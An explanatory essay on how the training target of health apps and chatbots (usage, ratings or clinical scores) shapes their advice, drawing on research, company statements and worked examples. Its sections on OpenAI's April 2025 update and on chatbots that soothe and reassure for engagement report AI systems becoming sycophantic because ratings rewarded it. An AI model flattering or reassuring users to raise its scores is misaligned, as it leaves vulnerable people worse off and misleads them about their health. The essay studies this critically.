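# Engagement or clinical outcome: how the training target shapes what a health AI produces

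## What a health system is trained to maximise

Health apps, recommenders and chatbots answer medical questions, suggest exercises or reading, and in some cases deliver a course of treatment. Their developers pick a measurable quantity, called the optimisation target, such as minutes of use, star ratings or the score on a depression questionnaire, and adjust the product until it improves. Two products with the same medical knowledge can give quite different advice if their targets differ, and developers, clinicians and researchers disagree about which target a health product should have.

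Take a person with health anxiety, a lasting fear of serious illness that normal test results do little to settle. At one in the morning she has a headache, and she asks a chatbot whether it could be a brain tumour. The hour is ordinary enough: OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT outside normal clinic hours. (OpenAI counts 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. as clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, so 15 hours of every 24 fall outside them and the share is less striking than it sounds.)

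A good answer about headaches and tumours needs only a few medical facts, which are the same whatever the system is trained to maximise. Tumours cause very few headaches, and a few warning signs, such as a sudden, severe onset, a seizure, weakness on one side or new trouble with speech, call for urgent care. The training target affects what else the system says.

If developers tune a health AI for engagement, meaning use of the product measured in minutes, messages or return visits, the replies that score well are those that keep the conversation going. For a user with a headache, such a reply runs through possible causes, asks where the pain is, and offers to keep a headache diary and look at it with her tomorrow. A family doctor might ask the same questions, but this conversation has no natural end.

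A health system trained to maximise ratings learns from the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that the user gives right after reading a reply. The reply that rates best is warm and certain. It tells her that her symptoms are almost surely tension, that she was right to ask, and that she can sleep now. Her fear drops within a minute, and she gives her rating while it is still low.

A symptom target might be the user's score on an anxiety questionnaire eight weeks later. To improve that score, the reply should give the facts once and decline to repeat them, since repeated reassurance tends to keep this kind of worry going. It might mention that she has asked a similar question on each of the last four nights, suggest that she leave this one open until morning, and offer an exercise to help her do so, though she may well give the reply a thumbs-down.

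These replies come from many small adjustments made during training to raise a score, not from a script written by the company. The people who make the adjustments may sincerely want the user to get better.

### Where the target enters

A product's target can be the label a recommender predicts, the reward used to train a language model, or the measure used to choose between two versions of the product. These targets can differ within the same product.

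A recommender is a program that ranks items (videos, breathing exercises, whole apps) for a particular person. Developers train it on past records, each of which describes a person, an item and what happened next, called the label. The label might be whether the person clicked, how many minutes they watched or how many stars they gave. The program learns to predict the label for new pairs of person and item, and it shows each person the items with the highest predictions. If the developers choose a different label, the ranking changes, even though the rest of the code stays the same.

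By its own account, YouTube has changed how its recommender measures a good video. Its engineers treated a click as a sign of a good video until they saw that people clicked on videos they did not then watch. In 2012 they added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later they asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because not everyone answers surveys, they trained a model to predict the missing answers, which they check against real answers held back from training. Other feeds rely more directly on usage. PPC Land reported that X, which published its code in January 2026, ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them.

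Developers of mental-health products face the same choice of label. IntelliCare is a suite of small apps for depression and anxiety. According to *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, its recommender used data on how about 100,000 people used the apps to find the ones a given person was more likely to use. The researchers also collected depression and anxiety scores from trial participants, but only at the start, at weeks four and eight, and at three and six months. *Scalable Precision Psychiatry With an Objective Measure of Psychological Stress* (2025) explores training a therapy recommender on stress readings, which are available much sooner. Patients take them with a 30-second selfie scan before and after each audio session.

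A chatbot composes its answers rather than ranking a list. Its policy, the rule for choosing what to say, is stored in billions of numerical weights that turn the conversation so far into probabilities for the next words. Reinforcement learning changes that policy by scoring the model's responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to their reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward is just that numerical rating. Over many rounds, any habits of tone or content that go with higher ratings become more common, whether or not anyone intended them.

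For most open conversation, no formula gives the right answer, so developers use preference training. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts those choices. In the usual set-up, if two replies have equal scores, people are predicted to choose each half the time, and if one scores a point higher, they are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores, which cost far less than new human judgements. The reward model depends heavily on who compared the replies and what they knew. A lay rater who spends half a minute on the headache question and a psychiatrist who has the case history would produce different reward models, and so different chatbots.

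Developers usually combine several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI says the factors it considers include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an April 2025 update, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

Even a product that learns nothing from data has a target if its makers use a number to choose between versions. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions to random groups of users and compares the results, a method with the same statistical roots as the clinical trial. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a test yields hundreds or thousands of metrics, and it is usually easy to find one that improved. The company therefore has to agree on an "overall evaluation criterion", ideally a single figure, that reflects its long-term aims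 but can be measured in a short experiment. Sessions per user can be a key component, and the final result usually rests on one or two weeks of data. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running over 20,000 experiments a year when the article appeared, so companies can use such a criterion to make a very large number of small decisions about a product.

A two-week test ends too early to measure an outcome from a questionnaire that patients fill in at week eight. Kohavi and colleagues write that technology companies deal with such delays by using early indicators, and use a holdout experiment to see whether the long-term metrics differ. For treatments that need a regulator's approval, Strauss, Flannery and colleagues (2022) warn in *Meaningful engagement* that A/B tests may not be feasible on safety or regulatory grounds. They recommend a series of small studies under ethical review before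 any public release.

A product can also be judged by a measure that played no part in its design. Ginger, an app that offers coaching and therapy, had recommenders that matched exercises to a user's sign-up answers or to the text of a coaching conversation. Neither method learned from usage data. In *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care*, Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues (2023) judged them in the app by completion rate, the number of times users finished a content card divided by the number of times they viewed one. They chose this rate as a proxy for engagement and left clinical outcomes to later trials. At OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the April 2025 model behaved slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. The company released the model and withdrew it within days.

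### The candidate targets

Two of the measures in use, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, are short questionnaires that patients complete themselves. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, one for each criterion of a major depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Patients mark how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at a score of 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 scores anxiety the same way, with seven questions and a total from 0 to 21.

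Improvement is defined by convention. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* gives two rules for the PHQ-9. The stricter rule applies to people who start at 10 or above, and requires their score to halve and end below 10. The looser rule requires a fall of at least 5 points. A drop from 20 to 14 meets only the looser rule. PHQ-9 scores also match diagnoses imperfectly. In pooled figures that *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (2025) cites, a cut-off of 10 flags 88% of the people identified as depressed in a semi-structured psychiatric interview, and wrongly flags 14% of the others.

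| Target | When it arrives | How many users supply it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | At once | All; the software logs it | Whether the time helped; a quick, good answer scores low |
| Return visits | Days to weeks | All; the software logs it | Why the person came back; people who recover and leave look like failures |
| Subscriptions | At each renewal, monthly or yearly | Paying users only | The health of people who cannot pay; renewals out of habit |
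| Ratings | Seconds to minutes | Those who choose to respond | Later effects, and errors that the user cannot spot |
| Reported mood | Minutes | Those who answer the prompt | Whether the change lasts |
| PHQ-9 or GAD-7 change | Weeks to months | Those who fill in the form at least twice | People who dropped out; much of daily life |
| Function (work, self-care, mobility) | Weeks to months | Few, unless the product asks or has access to records | Distress in people who keep going regardless |
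| Survival | Often years | All whose records the developer can link, but few die in any one period | The quality of the life |
| Clinicians' marks | Hours to weeks | None directly; clinicians review a sample of conversations | Whether the patient got better |

In medicine, a clinical endpoint is a health result that a trial would accept as its outcome, such as remission, function or survival. A surrogate endpoint is an intermediate medical measure that researchers use to predict a clinical endpoint, such as blood pressure for strokes. Minutes of use and subscription renewals are proxy metrics rather than endpoints of either kind. They are easy to measure and stand in for something else.

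The fast measures also produce the most data. If an app has 100,000 users who each have ten conversations in eight weeks, the developer gets a million session lengths. If users rate one conversation in fifty, there are 20,000 ratings. If one user in twenty completes a questionnaire at the start and end of the eight weeks, there are only 5,000 changes in score. Each change reflects all ten conversations and doesn't show which replies helped or harmed the user. Even a developer who cares about patients can therefore drift towards the fast measures in the top half of the table.

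Among the usage measures, return visits are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI repeated in January 2026 that it does not optimise for time spent. But the 2025 statement treats daily, weekly or monthly return as evidence of usefulness, and expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe long term. That seems fair for most tasks, but it counts the woman with the headache, who closes the chat after two minutes and comes back the next night with a new symptom, the same as a user who returns because last week's advice worked. Strauss and colleagues, who develop treatment apps, distinguish products by what people come for. Return visits are an excellent measure for TikTok, whose users want entertainment, but a patient who opens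 a depression app every day for months without improving has not received the help the app is meant to provide.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can be a good proxy until it becomes a target for optimisation. This is the popular version of a point the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control.

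Suppose a meditation app's records show that people with longer sessions feel better. They do because, so far, people have mostly stayed when the exercises helped. The developer then trains a recommender to lengthen sessions. Better exercises can do this, but so can autoplay or a streak that users are afraid to break. The training target doesn't distinguish between these methods, so the recommender learns to use whichever works, and session length gradually stops tracking whether users feel better.

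Choosing a product version by a measure of benefit can yield much less benefit than the measure suggests. The measure can be written as M = V + E, where V is the real benefit and E is everything else that affects the measure. If V and E are independent and normally distributed across versions, a developer who picks a version for its high M can expect only a fraction of its lead over the average M to be real benefit. That fraction is var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)), which is one half when the variances are equal and one tenth when E has three times the standard deviation of V.

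In this mild case, health still improves, but by less than the dashboard shows. The outcome is worse when whatever raises E also lowers V. Reassurance, for example, can lengthen a conversation but leave the patient more worried the next day. The measure can then rise while she ends up worse off than when she started. This risk grows with the number of options tested, so reinforcement learning over millions of scored replies is far more likely to find ways to raise the score without the benefit than a company comparing three page layouts a year. Medical measures can fail in the same way, since a PHQ-9 total only records a patient's answers on a form.

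### Palliation and treatment

Palliation relieves symptoms or distress without treating their cause. Suppose the headache did come from a tumour. A steroid can reduce the swelling around the tumour and ease the pain within days, but the tumour remains. Surgery or radiotherapy treats the tumour but may leave the patient feeling worse for weeks. Anyone who compared the two by how patients felt in the first week would choose the steroid. Reassurance at one in the morning works in roughly the same way as the steroid, easing the patient's fear without treating its cause.

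Palliation is sometimes the right goal. For a person with a terminal illness, comfort may be the whole aim of care, and a system that maximised survival could push towards treatment the patient does not want. Much chronic pain has no cause that a doctor can remove, and somebody in a panic may only need to get through the night. Relief does harm when a patient with a treatable illness gets it instead of treatment, feels better for now, and stops looking for help.

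A mood rating at the end of the conversation can rise as much for the dying patient as for the woman with the headache. To judge whether the rise is a success, a developer has to know what each person needs from care and, in her case, check again some weeks later.

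## The case for optimising use and user ratings

Most people who install a health app stop opening it before it could have helped them. Developers who tune a health product for use or ratings can argue from this problem without believing that time spent in an app is beneficial in itself.

### An unused treatment cannot work

*Understanding Engagement Strategies in Digital Interventions for Mental Health Promotion* (Saleem, Kühne and colleagues, 2021) calls engagement "critical" to whether digital mental-health programmes work. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* (2022) puts engagement first among the problems facing developers of apps that people use without a coach or therapist.

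The best-known figures come from *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019), which used records from a commercial panel of phone users rather than data from developers. It covered 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression and emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installs. For the median app, 69.4% of new users opened it the day after installing it, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. People who opened an app spent a median of 13 minutes a day on it, so the difficulty was getting users to return.

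Newer estimates of dropout look lower. Kidman, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps*, reviewed 18 studies with about 526,000 participants and found that a median of 70% had stopped using the apps within 100 days. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Baumel and colleagues counted the people who opened an app on day 30 itself, so they would usually miss somebody who meditates every Sunday. The studies in the later review counted an app as abandoned only after a longer period without use, such as one, two or four weeks. Their results also vary widely. Half the users left within days in two of the studies, but in another that took about 240 days.

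Retention is higher in trials, partly because research staff stay in touch with participants and sometimes pay them to fill in forms. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort* (2024) cites a review in which self-help mental-health programmes kept between 40% and 100% of their participants. Even so, retention for one app in *Smartphone apps for mental health*, a 2025 systematic review, fell from 90% in the first week to 50% at eight weeks.

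To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an app lowers PHQ-9 scores by 5 points in people who still open it after a month, and does nothing for anyone else. If 3.3% of installers last that long, the average benefit per installer is 0.17 points. Making the treatment a fifth more effective would raise the average to 0.20, while doubling the share who stay would raise it to 0.33. A developer might achieve that doubling with reminders and a clearer first screen, without a better therapy. This calculation assumes that people who stay because of a reminder benefit as much as those who would have stayed anyway, which only trials can settle.

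Developers don't always need tricks to keep users. Across the 16 studies that Saleem and colleagues reviewed, the features that seemed to keep users best were personal feedback, contact with other users and support from a coach. A clinician might recommend all three for other reasons. The studies were small and seldom set out to measure engagement, so this evidence is at best suggestive. Still, a developer trying to keep users could end up paying for more human help.

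### A signal from every conversation

Usage records arrive sooner than symptom scores, and they also cover the people who quit. Baumel and colleagues cite a report that only 3.5% of users of Happify, a well-being app, completed a six-week assessment. A developer who learned only from those people would tune the product for its most persistent users and know nothing about the other 96.5%, even though the software had logged their last sessions.

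Ginger, the coaching and therapy app, used such records to compare ways of recommending content. Its library held more than 200 cards (meditations, videos, readings) that mostly took two to ten minutes. New users answered two questions, on how they felt and which parts of life it affected. Chaturvedi and colleagues had six coaches mark which of the possible answers each of 170 cards could help with, then combined the marks into a list of numbers for each card. A three-minute meditation might get 0.72 for "anxious", 0.11 for "depressed", 0.02 for "grieving" and 0.20 for "social life". A user who ticks "anxious" and "depressed" gets the list 1, 1, 0, 0.

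The program then compares the two lists by their cosine similarity. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. For this user and this meditation, it is 0.83 divided by 1.07, or about 0.78. The app ranks the cards by this figure and, for variety, swaps a third of them for random cards from the same categories.

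If the user has had a conversation of more than 15 messages with a coach in the past 60 days, the system scores cards differently. A language model turns each important message and each card's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A card's score is its similarity to the message it matches best.

Over 68 days in 2021, users finished 46.9% of the cards they opened from conversation-based recommendations, 42.1% of those based on sign-up answers and 37.1% of random ones. A developer can get such a result in about two months without asking anyone to fill in a form. But the app did not assign the methods at random. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that people who had talked at length with a coach may have been keener from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

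Another of their results shows that completion rates can mislead. Users finished only 36.9% of the cards that coaches chose and sent as homework, about the same as for random cards. The researchers suspect that users disliked scrolling back through the chat to find them. If so, the completion rate partly reflected the app's layout, and a developer who judged the coaches' choices by it would conclude that they were no better than chance.

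Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, went further than Ginger and trained them on use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) compares several training targets, although the product is for entertainment and its language model is now old and small.

The researchers started with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot's reply, and a record of what the user did next. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took their labels from users' behaviour. The simplest label was 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation ended there. Another gave a 0 to any reply the user asked the chatbot to redo and a 1 to the rest. A small reward model learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation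 before it. Then, each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The researchers did not change the chatbot's own weights.

Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training records added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. When the model was trained on 24 million records and given more of each conversation as input, chats ran about 50% longer than they did without it. Developers are unlikely to be able to collect eight-week symptom scores on that scale.

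Irvine and colleagues also followed groups of new users for 30 days, and compared three reward models with the same chatbot on its own.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in messages per conversation | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows are hard to tell apart, but both are well above the first. The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. One likely reason is that users ask for another reply when they dislike the one they have just read, but may end a chat for unrelated reasons, such as having to go to work.

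Star ratings were a weaker signal. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models trained to predict at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%. The rare low ratings seem to have carried most of the information. OpenAI similarly says of its own ratings that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Developers who train on ratings may therefore do better to focus on avoiding low ratings than on earning top ones.

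### The user as judge

Another argument for ratings is that users have the right to say whether a conversation helped them. No blood test measures distress, and the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is also a self-report. A developer who replaces user ratings with a questionnaire is still relying on self-report, but with questions that somebody else chose. A company or clinician needs a good reason to discount an adult's statement that a conversation made her feel better.

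This view has had supporters inside the industry for years. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff argued in 2020 over Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's language model. Some thought the arrangement was too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

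Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in South Bend, Indiana, makes the case from the user's side in WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI*. She had just finished a master's degree and had friends nearby, but felt lonely, jittery and irritable. She told ChatGPT to act as her therapist and best friend, and named it Bhumi. It asked her for three wins from each day and encouraged her to keep a journal. By her count, she used it for 540 hours between 31 October and March, or roughly four hours a day. A human therapist seeing her for one hour a week would take more than ten years to give her that much time.

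She says she is now "a healthy, normal person" because of it. She points out that a therapist costs money and sees her for only an hour or two, while she may feel low at two in the morning. With unlimited money she would see a therapist but also keep Bhumi. When asked about red flags, Michael Alcee, a clinical psychologist on the same programme, said he liked that she had told the chatbot to be brutally honest with her.

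Her account is good evidence of what she values and could afford. It is weaker evidence of the chatbot's effect, since loneliness after a big life change can lift over several months anyway. It also doesn't help a developer choose a training target, because a system would count her as a success whether it was trained on her hours of use, her opinion of the product or her reported recovery. The choice matters for people in whom these measures disagree.

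### Return visits and renewals

In August 2025, OpenAI made a business argument for letting users judge its product. It rejected time spent as a measure of success and said it cares whether people leave having done what they came for. It told users that "Our goals are aligned with yours", since people will keep paying for ChatGPT if it helps them. On this view, the company doesn't have to choose between its income and the user's good, because subscribers decide every month whether the product is worth the money.

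The statement also announced reminders during long sessions. A pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the idea came from a study of ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Safety researchers suggested it, but the company adopted it only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The reminder can shorten a session but does not lower the count of return visits, because a user who takes the break and comes back the next day still counts as a return visit.

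Return visits avoid part of the objection to counting minutes, because people decide to come back hours or days later, away from autoplay and half-finished conversations. A short, correct answer does not lower the developer's score on this measure, and padding raises it only if people like it enough to return. Subscription renewal is an even stricter test, because it costs money and rival products are easy to find. Chai's figures also support the distinction, since the replies that kept people talking were not the ones that did most to bring them back.

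Retention is harder to defend as a target when people leave an app because it has helped them, since the target counts each of them as a failure. Baumel and colleagues found that breathing-exercise apps had a median retention of zero on day 30, and suggest that people may have learned the exercise and no longer needed the app. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* (2022) cites a review of more than 100,000 users in which the average health app lasted 5.5 days, and also notes that some who leave may have "gotten what they need". Kidman and colleagues found that, in three of the six studies that asked people why they had stopped, some had reached their fitness goal. The same studies also list boredom, hidden costs and confusing design as reasons, and nobody knows what share of all departures are successes.

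Recovery is less likely to reduce use of a general assistant such as ChatGPT than use of a depression app, because a user who gets over her insomnia may still want help with other tasks, such as writing emails. She may also come back for that help even if the advice she got on sleep was poor. OpenAI can therefore track return visits without penalising recovery, but mainly because the visits carry so little information about health.

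How often users return also matters. The August statement treats daily, weekly and monthly returns alike. Two months later, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A weekly user who becomes a daily one counts towards that goal whether she has found new uses for ChatGPT or become more anxious. In testing, users had also been more likely to return daily to the flattering April 2025 model.

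A simpler weakness of renewals in health care is that the patient often isn't the customer. Ginger's users got the app through an employer or a health plan, so they didn't decide whether to renew the contract.

### Meaningful engagement

Strauss and colleagues, the treatment-app developers, propose "meaningful engagement" as a way to keep the speed of usage data without counting every visit as a success. They compare an app to a tablet, which contains a drug and the material that carries it. The exercise a patient does in the app is the active ingredient, while opening a screen only delivers the treatment.

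Their worked example is an app for depressed adolescents, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. The developers first settle what the product is for, in this case a fall in the PHQ score. They then list what predicts improvement when teenagers have this therapy face to face, and look for something in the app that corresponds to each item:

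| In face-to-face therapy | In the app |
|---|---|
| Turning up each week | Weekly active use |
| Doing the homework | Completing set exercises, such as planning and logging activities |
| A good relationship with the therapist | Answers to a short questionnaire about that relationship |
| Parents who take part | Tasks that parents complete, and ratings of their support |

Most technology companies would measure weekly active use, which Strauss and colleagues call generic. They choose the logged activities instead. These are part of behavioural activation, in which a depressed person plans and does things that bring pleasure or a sense of achievement. Logging them is the closest the app comes to the part of the therapy that is supposed to work.

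The team then looks for ways to raise that number. They might break an activity into smaller steps and give points for each, or let teenagers choose their own rewards. One of the recommended small studies then tests whether teenagers complete more activities with the change, and whether their PHQ scores fall at least as much as with the old version. If both are true and the change is safe, everyone gets it.

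This keeps most of what the advocates of engagement want. The developer still gets a daily figure and a reason to keep people from dropping out in the first week. A teenager who completes her activities for eight weeks, recovers and deletes the app no longer counts as a failure. Strauss and colleagues also raise the question of a minimum effective dose, the least use that produces the benefit. A developer who knew that dose could stop trying to increase use once a patient had reached it.

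Finding the active ingredient is hard because activity logs could predict recovery without contributing to it. Teenagers who are already getting better have more energy for planning a walk or seeing a friend. Strauss and colleagues accept that causation is difficult to establish, and that researchers still haven't agreed on the active ingredients of face-to-face therapy after decades of trials. They recommend relying on theory, interviewing users and registering hypotheses in advance. They also suggest that a lasting correlation between the chosen behaviour and recovery "may be a good indication" that developers have picked the right one. Given Goodhart's law, that seems too generous when a whole team will be trying to increase the measured behaviour.

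Points for logging an activity also give users a reason to log activities they never did. The count would then rise while PHQ scores stayed the same or fell more slowly, and only a comparison of symptoms would reveal the problem. Small studies are poor at detecting such differences. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. A feature that made the treatment slightly worse could easily pass a quick study with 50 teenagers in each group.

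## The objection that these targets teach relief instead of treatment

Critics of engagement and ratings as training targets can accept that a treatment nobody uses is worthless and still worry about what a system learns to give the people who keep using it. In some illnesses, the reply that comforts a patient tonight differs from the one that would make her better in two months, and a target measured tonight rewards the comforting reply.

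Psychiatric Times' *Human Kindness Is a Key Advantage in Our Competition With Chatbot Therapists* (2026) applies this worry to chatbots. Its authors, Frances and Ruffalo, are both academics in psychiatry. They argue that a human therapist can tell when "comfort shades into avoidance" and will then challenge the patient, while chatbots validate and soothe because their makers put engagement first. The essay offers little evidence about how training produces this behaviour, but the argument behind it has four premises that people can check:

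1. Some effective treatments make patients feel worse before they help.
2. Some kinds of relief keep an illness going.
3. The developer reads the target before the difference in health shows.
4. Training makes whatever scores higher at that moment more common.

If all four claims hold, a system will drift towards relief even where relief keeps people ill. The claims about treatment and relief are empirical, and are true of some illnesses but not others. The claim that developers measure the target too early has to be checked for each product, which anyone with access to its training data could do. The claim about training follows from what optimisation is, so it needs no clinical evidence.

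The objection still has a gap, because it also assumes that users rate comforting sessions above ones that treat them. That is an empirical claim about their judgement as well as their feelings, since a patient who feels worse after a session may still rate it highly if she sees the point of it.

### When relief maintains the illness

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) has unwanted thoughts, for example that she has left the gas on, and quiets them with rituals such as checking the cooker. Asking her husband whether it is off can serve the same purpose. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, his answer makes the danger seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to him. Her relief is temporary, though, and because she always asks, she never learns that nothing would have happened if she hadn't.

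Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people soon doubt the reassurance they receive and ask for more. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, both groups of patients said that the urge to ask was hard to resist, took up time and interfered with their lives. A chatbot trained on approval would learn to give reassurance while the user learns to ask for it.

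In exposure therapy, by contrast, the patient lists the situations she fears and faces them in order of difficulty, without performing the ritual or asking the question that would normally end her fear. Her anxiety rises at first, and she has to stay with it long enough to learn that it passes and that the disaster she fears does not happen. Phobias persist in much the same way as OCD. Someone who crosses the road to avoid dogs feels better each time but stays afraid of them.

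Much of the evidence that reassurance maintains anxiety is correlational. People with OCD who seek reassurance tend to have more severe obsessions, but severe obsessions could equally lead people to seek reassurance. A study that followed patients over time gives a better idea of what happens after a doctor reassures someone.

*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. The patients filled in an anxiety questionnaire before a check-up, straight afterwards, a week later and just before their next check-up. The researchers also recorded the consultations, counted the doctors' reassuring remarks and found at least some reassurance in 97% of consultations. On average, patients' anxiety fell straight after the check-up but had returned to its original level by the next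 one.

Patients whose doctors had reassured them about a symptom by offering a plan, such as a promise of tests, tended to be more anxious a week later. Among the patients who were most anxious at the start, those who heard a lot of unprompted reassurance ("you look well") tended to get worse by the next appointment, while those who heard little tended to improve.

These results are better evidence that relief is brief than that reassurance does harm. Nobody assigned patients to hear more or less reassurance, and across the whole group the link between unprompted reassurance and later anxiety was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. The immediate fall in anxiety did not depend on how much reassurance the doctor gave or what kind it was, so a mood rating taken right after the appointment would not have favoured the more reassuring doctors, which counts against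 the objection. But nearly all the doctors gave some reassurance, so nobody can tell from these data how patients would have felt with none.

In insomnia, treatment and relief differ from the first night. Sleep restriction, a standard part of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, limits time in bed to roughly the time a person sleeps. Someone who spends eight and a half hours in bed but sleeps for six might get a six-hour window. She will probably be sleepier for the first week or two. Then she usually starts to fall asleep faster and wake less often, and the therapist lengthens the window. A sedative can help on the first night, but it doesn't change the habits that keep her awake, and her sleep may get worse for a while when she stops taking it. If an app collected a rating every morning, the sedative would probably have much higher ratings after a week.

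Many treatments don't present this conflict. An inhaler is the right treatment for an asthma attack and relieves it at once, and behavioural activation can be pleasant from the start. The objection applies when patients have to tolerate discomfort to get better, as they do in much of the treatment of anxiety.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how training could act on such a conflict. Suppose a chatbot for anxiety can either reassure a worried user or guide her through graded exposure. Over eight weeks, the two approaches have these results:

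| | Sessions per user | Mean rating out of 5 | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 40 | 4.6 | 14 | 14 |
| Graded exposure | 10 | 3.4 | 14 | 7 |

Let p be the probability that the chatbot reassures, starting at 0.5. The average rating is 4.6p + 3.4(1 − p), and the developer uses a training rule that adjusts p to raise it. The rule works on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1. The slope of the average rating with respect to the log-odds is 1.2p(1 − p), where 1.2 is the gap between the two ratings. With a step size of 0.5, each step therefore adds 0.6p(1 − p) to the log-odds.

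The first step adds 0.15 and takes p from 0.50 to 0.54. After ten steps p is 0.79, and at step 22 it passes 0.9. By then the average rating has risen from 4.0 to about 4.5, so the product seems to be getting better, but the average improvement on the GAD-7 has fallen from 3.5 points to 0.7. The update doesn't use GAD-7 scores, so p would have followed the same path even if reassurance had made users worse. Training on the number of sessions would also raise p, because reassurance brings four times as many.

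If the developer adds w points of reward for each point of improvement on the GAD-7, reassurance still earns 4.6, but exposure earns 3.4 + 7w. Exposure earns more once w exceeds 1.2/7, or about 0.17. At twice that weight, exposure leads by 1.2 points, as reassurance did before, and p falls as fast as it rose.

The difficulty with this remedy is collecting the scores. If one user in twenty completes the week-eight form and the developer gives no credit for the rest, the average bonus for exposure falls from 7w to 0.35w, and w has to exceed 3.4. The reward would then depend heavily on the few users who complete the form.

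A real chatbot chooses among far more than two replies, and its ratings are noisier. The rating gap of 1.2 is also an assumption, and the drift starts only if comforting replies are rated higher.

### Doctors under the same pressure

Patients' ratings of doctors show a gap between satisfaction and effective treatment in ordinary medicine too. Most infections of the nose, throat and airways are viral, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but some patients want them anyway. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) examined ratings from an American telemedicine service. The sample had 8,437 visits with 85 doctors, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and two-thirds ended with an antibiotic. Healthcare Dive reports that 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the visit top marks, compared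 with 72% of those who got no prescription. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes the same pattern in more than 12,000 visits for children.

Six years later, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, looked at a service that trains its clinicians to avoid needless antibiotics and to explain why. They used 47,695 rated visits for colds and similar infections or bronchitis, and left out patients with other conditions that might have called for an antibiotic. Clinicians prescribed one in only 14.8% of the visits. The gap in ratings was much smaller but had not gone away:

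| What the patient received | Top marks, Martinez and colleagues | Five stars, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |
| Another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| Antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

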